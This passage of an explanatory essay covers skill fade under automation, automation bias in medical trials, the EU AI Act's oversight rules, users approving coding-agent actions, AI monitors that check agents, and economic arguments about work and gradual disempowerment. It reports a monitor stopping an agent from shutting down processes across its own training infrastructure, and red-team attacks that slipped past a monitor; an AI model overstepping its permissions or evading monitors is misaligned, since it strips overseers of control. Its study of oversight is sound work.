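If people lose 20% of their skill per period, the starting level rises to 1.95, almost twice what the work requires. A promise to retrain people after a breakdown is therefore worth little where skill fades fast and returns slowly.

To find out how much skill people have, Gan and Gan propose planting known errors in work that is otherwise sound and asking people to find them without the checker. The score has to include false alarms, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error. They use a standard measure from psychology:

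d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work wrongly rejected)

The function *z* converts each percentage to a position on a bell curve. A person who catches half of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of sound work scores 1.645, and one who catches 90% with the same false alarm rate scores 2.926. In the model, skill increases with the square of this score, so the second person needs more than three times as much skill. During a breakdown, staff can also catch more errors without becoming more skilled if they tolerate more false alarms. If the staff with the strong checker wrongly reject 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%.

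The numbers come from chosen values, not from a real organization. The main result also assumes that skill becomes less useful as the checker improves. The opposite may be true for some tools. For example, a better scan may show details that only an expert can interpret, which could be a reason to keep more skill. Gan and Gan propose a trial in which teams receive a checking tool in random order and take regular tests without it. This would also separate the effects of the tool from those of busier clinics or different patients, which the Polish study could not do.

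### When losing a skill does no harm

The operators at the Texas chemical plant were once skilled at opening sticky valves with a crowbar. If the new valves don't stick, they don't need to practice that skill. Arithmetic may be similar. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They add that generative AI may have different effects, because students using a calculator still decide what to calculate, while generative AI can also do the reasoning.

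Van de Sande and colleagues argue that when AI reliably takes over part of a task, doctors may move their attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel or judging which growths matter. They think this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

A misleading tool is the hardest of these to prepare for. People notice when a screen goes dark, but they need some skill to notice when the information on it is wrong. They don't necessarily need to be able to do the whole task. For example, an operator who checks a computer's fuel blend by laboratory test can safely lose the skill of calculating the blend. But a programmer who reviews code has no equivalent test for many kinds of fault, and Shen and Tamkin's assisted group did worst at finding faults.

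Not everyone has to keep a skill. A hospital group could maintain one well-practised team if it could reach patients in time. People can also relearn a forgotten skill if the work can wait, but they need someone to teach them. A plant can borrow a teacher from another plant that still runs by hand, but not if the whole industry automated in the same decade and stopped taking apprentices.

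## Whether human overseers catch the errors of AI

A programmer who can still recognize bad code may approve some anyway, because an overseer needs more than skill. Suppose a welfare office uses AI to recommend which families should lose a benefit, and an official reviews each recommendation before the office acts on it. The official needs to see the family's file as well as the AI's conclusion, and must be competent enough to notice when a recommendation breaks the benefit rules. The official also needs time, and reviewing 400 cases in an eight-hour day leaves only 72 seconds for each. Finally, the official needs the authority to reject a recommendation and a reason to do so. If the office records every rejection as a delay, an official who wants a good appraisal will approve nearly everything.

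Having more of one of these doesn't make up for lacking another. For example, a course on the benefit rules won't help an official who has no time to open the file.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under *Article 14*, the company that supplies a system must enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the law mentions by name. Overseers must also be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

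Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers the information overseers receive and their technical means to intervene. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies how long a review should take or gives overseers a reason to object, although a court might decide that the "necessary support" in Article 26 includes time.

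The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is probably the weakest part. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on suppliers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. It also says the awareness requirement is likely to be hard to enforce. A supplier could presumably comply by adding a paragraph to the manual, which would not help the official who has 72 seconds per case.

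As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include both articles. According to Leaseurope, a trade association, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products such as machinery.

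### Wrong advice in controlled trials

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. The Polish doctors may have made this second kind of error when no marker appeared on the screen.

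Researchers first described the bias in aviation, but some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion* summarizes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were all right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

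| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists were less affected by the AI's suggestions, but even the very experienced ones got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the gap between their accuracy with right and wrong suggestions may come from the right ones helping them rather than the wrong ones misleading them.

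*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, tested whether AI errors mislead physicians even after training. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

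If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop was about 28 points in each. That is a large effect, especially since NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. But the trial had no group working without AI. Some of the difference reflects the benefit of good advice that the second group did not get, so the trial doesn't show that flawed advice was worse than none. The advice was also wrong in half the cases, which is an unusually high error rate.

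The harm from automation bias depends on how often the AI is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists worked both with and without an AI tool. Their answers got worse after using the tool in only 0.6% of observations, and improved more often than that. In 0.2% of observations, they adopted a wrong answer from the tool.

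People seem to use rough clues to decide when to trust an AI system. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians multiple-choice questions about skin disease. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources. They judged whether each source supported that answer and could then change their own. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

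These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign the sources. Checking the sources was also sensible, because the AI was right on 93% of questions when its sources seemed to support its answer and on 66% when they did not. But the check failed in some cases where the physicians most needed it, because the sources seemed to support a wrong answer.

### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

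The AI in this experiment seems to have helped the physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But an overseer's job is to improve on the AI, and the published counts imply that the AI alone was right 87.5% of the time.

| 736 decisions | AI's answer right | AI's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

The physicians corrected 31 of the AI's 92 wrong answers but replaced 67 of its 644 right answers with wrong ones. By the reliability formula for adding a person to a machine, they made the AI's results worse. But the AI improved the physicians' results, so a patient would still have been better off with an assisted physician than an unassisted one. Examining a patient also involves more than choosing from a list of answers.

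Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working separately, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). If scores follow a bell curve, a random score from people with AI would beat a random score from the better of the two alone about 40% of the time.

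The same researchers had reached similar results in 2024 from an almost entirely different set of studies, most of which used older kinds of AI. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. AI had improved a great deal between the two reviews, so better technology does not seem to have solved the problem.

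AI agents found the studies for the new review and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. Results also varied widely between studies. Whichever scored higher in an experiment, the person or the AI, may have been partly lucky, which makes "the better of the two" a slightly unfair standard. An organization choosing between them usually has to decide before it knows which will do better. Still, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that people with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone in medical studies that tested both.

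*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) provides contrary evidence. People working alone answered 55.5% of its questions correctly, and working with GPT-4o raised their performance by an average of 24 percentage points. Together they also did better than GPT-4o alone. People improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone, which they could not have done by copying its answers. The study attributes this to people's skill at getting useful information from the AI and checking it for errors.

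The design of the experiments may explain some of the poor results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 review. A typical study gave people about 30 tasks in one session, with no practice and no indication of whether their answers were right. People can hardly learn when to trust an AI if they never find out when it was wrong. In experiments where the AI explained its answers but people got no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty interval includes zero.

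None of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so the studies that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways. But many real overseers work without feedback. The welfare official may never learn which approved cuts were mistakes unless the office passes on the results of appeals.

### Green and Elish on oversight without control

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022) that rules requiring human oversight can make governments more willing to use bad systems. He examined 41 policies from around the world, which typically allow an agency to use a risky algorithm if a person reviews its output. Research suggests that people can't do this reliably, so the requirement offers false reassurance. The agency adopts an algorithm that it might otherwise have had to reject,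 and when something goes wrong, both the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 recommendations by the welfare office's AI would wrongly end a family's benefit, and the official catches 20 of these errors. The other 80 families lose their benefit. If the office would never have adopted the AI without an official to review it, the promise of oversight led to those 80 losses, even though oversight appears to have saved 20 families.

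The answer also depends on what the office did before. If officials working alone wrongly cut off 150 families in every 1,000 cases, the new arrangement is an improvement, even with poor oversight. Green's argument is strongest where an algorithm lets an agency do something it could not do before, such as check every family every month.

Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review both before the agency went ahead. This would move the main check from the individual official to the institution. Boguslaw's criticism in the 1960s had a similar implication, because the people who specify a system have usually made the larger decisions before an operator sees it.

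The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was more concerned with the overseer. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), she compared operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples was the crash of Air France 447, where she thought public accounts had blamed the pilots too much.

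The conviction of Airbus and Air France in 2026 shows that blame does not always stay with the human operator. A case from Arizona better fits the idea that it does. In 2018 one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's original emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, who had a television show playing on a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

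That driver was partly at fault, so the case also shows a difficulty with Elish's idea. Operators can be careless, and calling them crumple zones doesn't help a court decide how much blame they deserve. A fair test would be whether most competent people with the same information, time and controls would have prevented the harm. If most would have failed too, punishing one of them won't make the next accident less likely.

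Some researchers answer both critics by trying to improve oversight. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases, again with planted errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a coloured light rating each recommendation. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The improvement came from telling physicians which recommendations to check, so it would probably disappear or reverse when the light was wrong.

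This reply is compatible with Green's position, since he asked for evidence that oversight works. An office could test its officials with planted errors before relying on their oversight. A good result would address his concern about false reassurance, but it would not settle whether the office should use the algorithm at all.

Another reply is that human overseers have value even if they catch few errors, because somebody must be answerable for the decisions. Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people can bear moral responsibility and machines cannot. They accept that a person in the loop can't always intervene, for example when a high-frequency trade happens too fast for anyone to stop. A family that loses its benefit may reasonably want a named official to explain the decision and reconsider it. But the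 person who answers for the decision could be the director who bought the system and set the pace of work, rather than the person who approved it in 72 seconds, and Elish's argument is a good reason to prefer the director.

Wood and Rebera also think that people notice morally important features of a situation, and that nobody can reduce these features to rules. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier without detecting a reason not to attack. They add that if people could put this ability into rules, somebody would probably have programmed it already. This argument, like the defence of the Fitts list, is weaker now that machines learn from examples. It is stronger as an argument about responsibility than as a prediction of what machines will be unable to detect.

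### Approving the actions of an agent

A doctor with an AI adviser considers one recommendation at a time, but an AI agent may take hundreds of actions in a single task, such as editing files, running programs and sending messages. Many agents ask the user for permission before risky actions, which makes the user an overseer as well as a customer.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how users oversee its coding agent, Claude Code. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

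That is plausible, because somebody who approves every step has little need to interrupt. But the most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many interruptions were therefore ordinary management of the work, and the data don't show how many dangerous actions users stopped or missed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that experienced users don't intervene much more often. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

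Agents built by Anthropic's business customers had some human involvement in 87% of their actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of all their actions appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic used its own AI to classify the actions and could not see whether customers reviewed the work later.

By August 2026, users of Claude Code were approving 97% of its requests for permission, but this doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests were probably safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people notice danger, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic gave the same commands to an automatic check, a separate AI system that allows or blocks actions,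 and it blocked 89%.

| 1,053 dangerous commands | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers were hardly any use as a backup to the automatic check, catching only 6 of the 116 commands that it missed. Requiring both the tester and the check to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6% of those that should have been stopped, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

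Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why the automatic check was becoming the default. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose and might have assumed that no command could do real damage. They lacked a reason to use their authority, so programmers protecting their own company's data might do better. The comparison also doesn't show how many safe commands the automatic check would have blocked.

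People are less passive when an agent asks them about a larger decision. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. Some of these rejections were probably about taste or changed requirements rather than errors. But people can judge a plan against their own purpose, which may be hard to do with a request to run one command if they lack the context. The same overseer may therefore give more thought to fewer, larger decisions.

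### Do agents push people out of the loop?

In the August 2026 paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more plans, actions and explanations than a person can follow. The person relies on shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct because it passes its tests, and gets tired of approving things. Over time the person practises the underlying work less and becomes worse at judging it. Developers may train later agents on the approvals of inattentive users. This would reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make users even less attentive.

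In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Research on vigilance would predict this decline from fatigue, although testers who got through many requests quickly may have been less careful to begin with. The early rate was already low, so any effect of fatigue made an existing problem worse.

The evidence for lasting damage is weaker. The drop within a session doesn't show that anybody lost a skill, and a break might fix it. Mitchell and her co-authors cite self-reported trouble concentrating, studies of critical thinking and early measurements of brain activity during essay writing. None of these establishes that supervising agents for a year makes a programmer worse at finding faults. The rising rate of interruptions also doesn't fit an explanation of simple withdrawal. The training loop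 they describe is a reasonable warning, but they present it as a possible failure, not one they have observed.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts and expects the user to authorize it. This difference is real, but people may adapt by changing what they authorize, as the users who stopped approving every step seem to have done.

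The paper's remedies include having users record their own opinion before seeing the agent's, planting known errors to test whether overseers are paying attention, and limiting how long anyone supervises without a break. It also proposes that the person who checks the work should not be the one who benefits when it is finished. This last proposal is meant to give overseers a reason to object, which better screens and explanations can't do. But employers would have to pay for a second person, and monitoring overseers' attention can easily turn into workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges.

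In their framework *Keeping an Eye on AI* (March 2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues treat oversight as a job for an organization rather than for one person at a screen. They define it as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and judge it by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. Their example is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist can correct its reading of one patient's scan. Developers can look for a decline in accuracy over thousands of scans and retrain the tool, and a compliance officer can force them to do so if the hospital's patient reports reveal a problem.

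This division makes better use of people than having them approve every action. A developer with a year of results can detect a decline in the tool's accuracy that a radiologist couldn't see from one scan. The framework also warns against arrangements that give overseers "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm", a concern close to Elish's.

It sets out a plan for designing and documenting oversight but gives no evidence that oversight works. Its standard of reduced harm is right, but applying it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the overseers. A hospital could make this comparison by sending a random sample of scans for an additional review and counting the errors found.

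### AI that checks AI

If people can't read everything an agent does, a second AI model can check its actions. This model usually sees each proposed action with some context, such as the user's instructions, and estimates whether the action is dangerous. The system allows actions that seem safe, and blocks the others or sends them to a person. In Claude Code, the check targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic reports that the check stopped an agent from shutting down processes on about two thousand groups of its own programs, which would have disrupted training on hundreds of processors.

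An automated monitor is as thorough on the five-hundredth command as on the first, and it can save human reviewers time. In a hypothetical company, AI agents take 10,000 actions a day, ten of them dangerous. The monitor catches nine of these and also flags 1% of the safe ones, or about 100. A person who spends two minutes on each flag can review all 109 in under four hours. Reviewing every action at that pace would take more than 330 hours.

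About eleven of every twelve flags the monitor raises are false alarms, so the reviewer may start dismissing them by habit. The monitor also misses one dangerous action each day, which nobody sees. If the reviewer checks 100 random unflagged actions a day, the sample will include a missed dangerous action only about once in a hundred days. Planting known dangerous actions reveals what a monitor misses much faster, if they resemble the real ones.

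A monitor may also make the same mistake as the agent it checks if the two models learned from similar material. Using models from different developers should help. The coloured lights in the physicians' trial came from three families of model, but even different families can agree on a wrong answer. A monitor that reads only an agent's summary of its work can also miss something the agent left out. Mitchell and her colleagues recommend comparing such summaries with the raw record of actions.

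Monitors can also face deliberate attacks. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for safety, insert artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. The monitor missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. These attacks were designed to be difficult, so the rates don't measure how often it fails in normal use. Still, people outside the company were able to find failures and get them fixed, which the users approving individual commands had little chance of doing.

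When AI does the routine checking, therefore, people still have to decide what counts as dangerous. For example, Claude Code's check is supposed to never approve sending a company's secrets to an outside address, and companies can add their own rules. Writing such rules involves the same kind of choice as putting a price on smoke. People also have to investigate what the monitor missed and decide whether the agents should keep running.

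Some decisions still come back to people. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Like Bainbridge's operators, the user gets the cases that the automation could not settle, and may have had little recent practice at judging them. A company can make this easier by sending such cases to a colleague whose job is to review them, and pausing the agent until that person has had time to read what it was doing.

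## Whether people become unnecessary as AI improves

A company that sends an AI agent's hardest cases to a reviewer still needs the reviewer. Telephone companies, by contrast, used automation a century ago to replace most of the operators who connected local calls.

### Telephone operators

In 1920 the telephone company AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and almost all its operators were young, white, American-born women. A caller told the operator which line to connect, and she plugged a wire into the right socket. Mechanical switching let callers work the exchange equipment directly with a dial. The machine didn't need to understand speech, because callers now did part of the operator's job themselves.

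Cities changed to dial telephone service at different times, so *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) could compare 261 smaller cities that had changed by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that had not. After the change, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%. This removed about 2% of the jobs held by young women in the group AT&T hired from.

Most of the harm fell on women who were already operators. Feigenbaum and Gross followed them from one census to the next, using family trees to find those who had changed their names at marriage. Operators over 25 whose city changed to dial were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job at the next census than they would have been without the change. Among operators of all ages who were still working, the change raised the share who had moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 percentage points.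 A 1933 government report describes 78 women who lost these jobs in two cities. A year later, 51 of them had work, though many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

Young women who reached working age after the change were about as likely to have a job as those before them. More of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers, and most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. The estimates are imprecise, and Feigenbaum and Gross could not quite rule out, by the usual statistical standard, a fall in employment as large as the loss of operators' jobs. Nor could they rule out a 10% fall in wages. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after the change.

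AT&T's switches replaced telephone operators but could not do the work of typists or waiters, so the next generation could take those jobs instead. A technology that could also do those jobs might have a different effect.

### Waymo's cars

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel and gives more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which drivers count as comparable, but a difference this large over so many miles is unlikely to be luck.

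On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets.

A count of injury crashes leaves out this kind of failure, which could have killed a road worker. Cars running the same software can also all make the same mistake, as refinery shifts can when they follow one procedure. Waymo can correct the whole fleet at once if it knows how, but Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that one of the two recalls had no fix yet.

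Waymo still employs people to help its cars. The company's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that a car in a confusing situation can contact a remote worker. The worker views the car's camera feeds and answers a question, such as whether a lane is closed, or suggests a path. The software keeps control and can reject the suggestion. But nothing triggers a request if the software mistakenly classifies a closed road as open. Other staff clean, charge and retrieve the cars.

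### Simon's argument for continued employment

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, expected machines to become capable of nearly everything, but he also expected people to keep working. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be technically able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. The prediction was far too early, but Simon's argument about employment does not depend on the date.

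The argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that it is efficient to give each worker or machine the tasks at which it is relatively best. Simon imagined computers that were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. He expected such computers to reduce the proportion of bookkeepers in the workforce and increase that of stenographers.

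To see why, suppose an office has one computer and 100 people, each of whom can complete one page of accounts or one letter in an hour.

| Who does what for one hour | Pages of accounts | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Computer writes letters, people do accounts | 100 | 100 |
| Computer does accounts, people write letters | 1,000 | 100 |

The computer is better at both tasks, but the office gets ten times as many accounts and the same number of letters if it leaves the letters to people. This works because the office has only one computer. If a second one cost almost nothing, the office could use it for the letters and would have little reason to pay 100 people to write them.

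In The New York Review of Books in 1965, the sociologist Daniel Bell used Simon's example against Donald Michael's warnings about cybernation. He also cited a government survey of ten federal agencies where data-processing machines had affected 1,325,000 employees. Over three years the machines displaced only 1,600 of them, of whom about 32 (2%) lost their jobs. The survey was good evidence against an immediate crisis, but the machines of the time could do only a few office tasks, and demand for government staff was steady.

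Simon made a separate argument about wages in a 1965 book, which Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) explains. In a competitive economy with a single product, the price of a unit has to cover its labour and its capital:

wage × hours of labour + (1 + interest rate) × capital = 1

Suppose a unit of output that sells for 1 takes half an hour of labour and 0.4 units of capital, and the interest rate is 10%. Capital costs 0.44 with interest, which leaves 0.56 for half an hour's work, or a wage of 1.12 an hour. A new machine then cuts the labour to a tenth of an hour but raises the capital to 0.7. If interest stays at 10%, the wage rises to 2.30. If demand for the machines pushes interest up to 28%, the wage falls to 1.04, below the original 1.12. Simon thought technology could reduce wages only by making capital scarce in this way. The economist Ben Moll commented on the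 post that he and two colleagues, including Pascual Restrepo, were working on a model in which the supply of capital responds less freely and Simon's result no longer holds.

Simon's equation also assumes that making the product always takes some labour, so it can't be used to predict the wage once a machine can do the whole job.

### What happens to the wage

In the office example, a computer writes 100 letters an hour. If an hour of its time costs $2,000, each letter costs $20, and nobody will pay a typist more than that to write one. If the price of computer time falls to $200, the limit falls to $2. Comparative advantage means somebody will have a use for the typist, but not that the typist can live on the pay. Simon considered the case of horses, whose numbers fell soon after demand for them did. The number of people looking for work doesn't adjust that way, so wages may have to fall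 instead.

A low wage in dollars may still buy a lot if computers also make food and housing cheap. In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, works out where this process ends. He assumes that AI eventually can do all valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He divides work into "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and "supplementary" work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, which does not.

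His model implies that computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, possibly alongside people, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

output = A × (Q + H)

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to do what people do, and *A* is the output from each unit. People earn *A* × *H* in total, because their work saves that much computing. In the table, *A* is 1 and *H* is 100.

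| Computing power | Output | Total wages | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Wages don't fall to zero, because even abundant computing power has other uses. But they stop growing, and nearly all new income goes to whoever owns the computers. Pay for supplementary work is limited too, because it has to stay below the cost of automating that work.

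Restrepo argues that workers as a group end up with higher total wages than before AI. Suppose some of them moved to a zone without AI and produced what they used to. If they could earn more there than in the AI economy, they would already be doing that work in a competitive market. Their wages in the AI economy must therefore be at least as high as what they could earn in the zone. Individual workers can still lose a lot during the transition. Firms automate gradually when computing power is the scarce factor, but when computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, a new program can suddenly cut an occupation's pay.

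Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that workers are sure to benefit. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no computers, whereas workers today start from partial automation and may already have received some of the gains. His argument also depends on labour and computing being the only scarce resources. If they are not, people who wanted to farm as before might have to outbid a data centre for the land. Restrepo acknowledges this problem but thinks AI would also help expand supplies of land and energy.

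Thompson and his co-authors also question whether AI can replace people where customers want a person. A robot that ran faster than any sprinter would not replace the runners at the Olympics. This preference for people protects some jobs, though they think the economy could grow without automating those jobs.

They also objected that computing power might not grow fast enough. They pointed out that the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, was only 16%, even though spending per task had risen more than a thousandfold. ARC Prize, which runs the test, has since verified a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Their point about cost is harder to dismiss, because firms may keep employing people for years to do tasks that AI can do only at a higher price. Meanwhile,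 Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled at that pace since 2024.

### People in AI research

AI research is a good test of the limits of automation because AI companies have the best models and strong reasons to use them. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that October that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. The laboratory also reported no significant acceleration in its progress. It attributed one new model's unusually good result to more computing power and investment in the organization.

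A person who typed one sentence of instructions and a person who rewrote half the code could both count towards the 88%, so the figure doesn't show how much work people did. But even a small human contribution can limit the pace. If a change takes ten hours of programming and two hours of human direction, a machine that programs instantly makes the work six times as fast. After that, the work can only get faster if somebody automates or shortens the direction. In Restrepo's terms, direction is bottleneck work that computers cannot yet do, and the people who can do it should be well paid in the meantime. Beginners gain little from this arrangement if AI does the tasks they used to learn on, which may be one reason junior hiring has fallen.

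In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build its successors. His statement need not contradict the October report, because AI can help a great deal while people still direct most of the changes. The two are harder to reconcile on speed. Either progress accelerated after the October report, or Kavukcuoglu was crediting AI with gains that the laboratory had earlier attributed mainly to other causes.

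### Gradual disempowerment

Thompson and his co-authors also object to Restrepo on political grounds. Restrepo assumes that people earn what their work is worth, but the owners of AI companies might become powerful enough to change the rules. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI rebelling or anyone deciding to give up control.

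The argument begins with the reasons institutions serve people at all. People can vote and choose what to buy, but governments and companies also need their labor. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its population healthy and educated, and it depends on officials and soldiers who may refuse an order. A company depends on workers who can leave. If AI does the work, these reasons weaken. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of the money on lobbying, and a government that depends on their taxes has less reason to resist. Each step may look sensible, because an organization that keeps people in jobs that AI does better will fall behind its rivals.

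This happened on a small scale to Shell's workers in 1962, when their strike lost much of its force because the company could run its refineries without them. Boguslaw worried that designers would gain power over operators, but designers could also lose their influence once AI does their work. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine compare the danger to the one in countries with large oil revenues, where rulers can neglect their citizens because they don't need to tax them.

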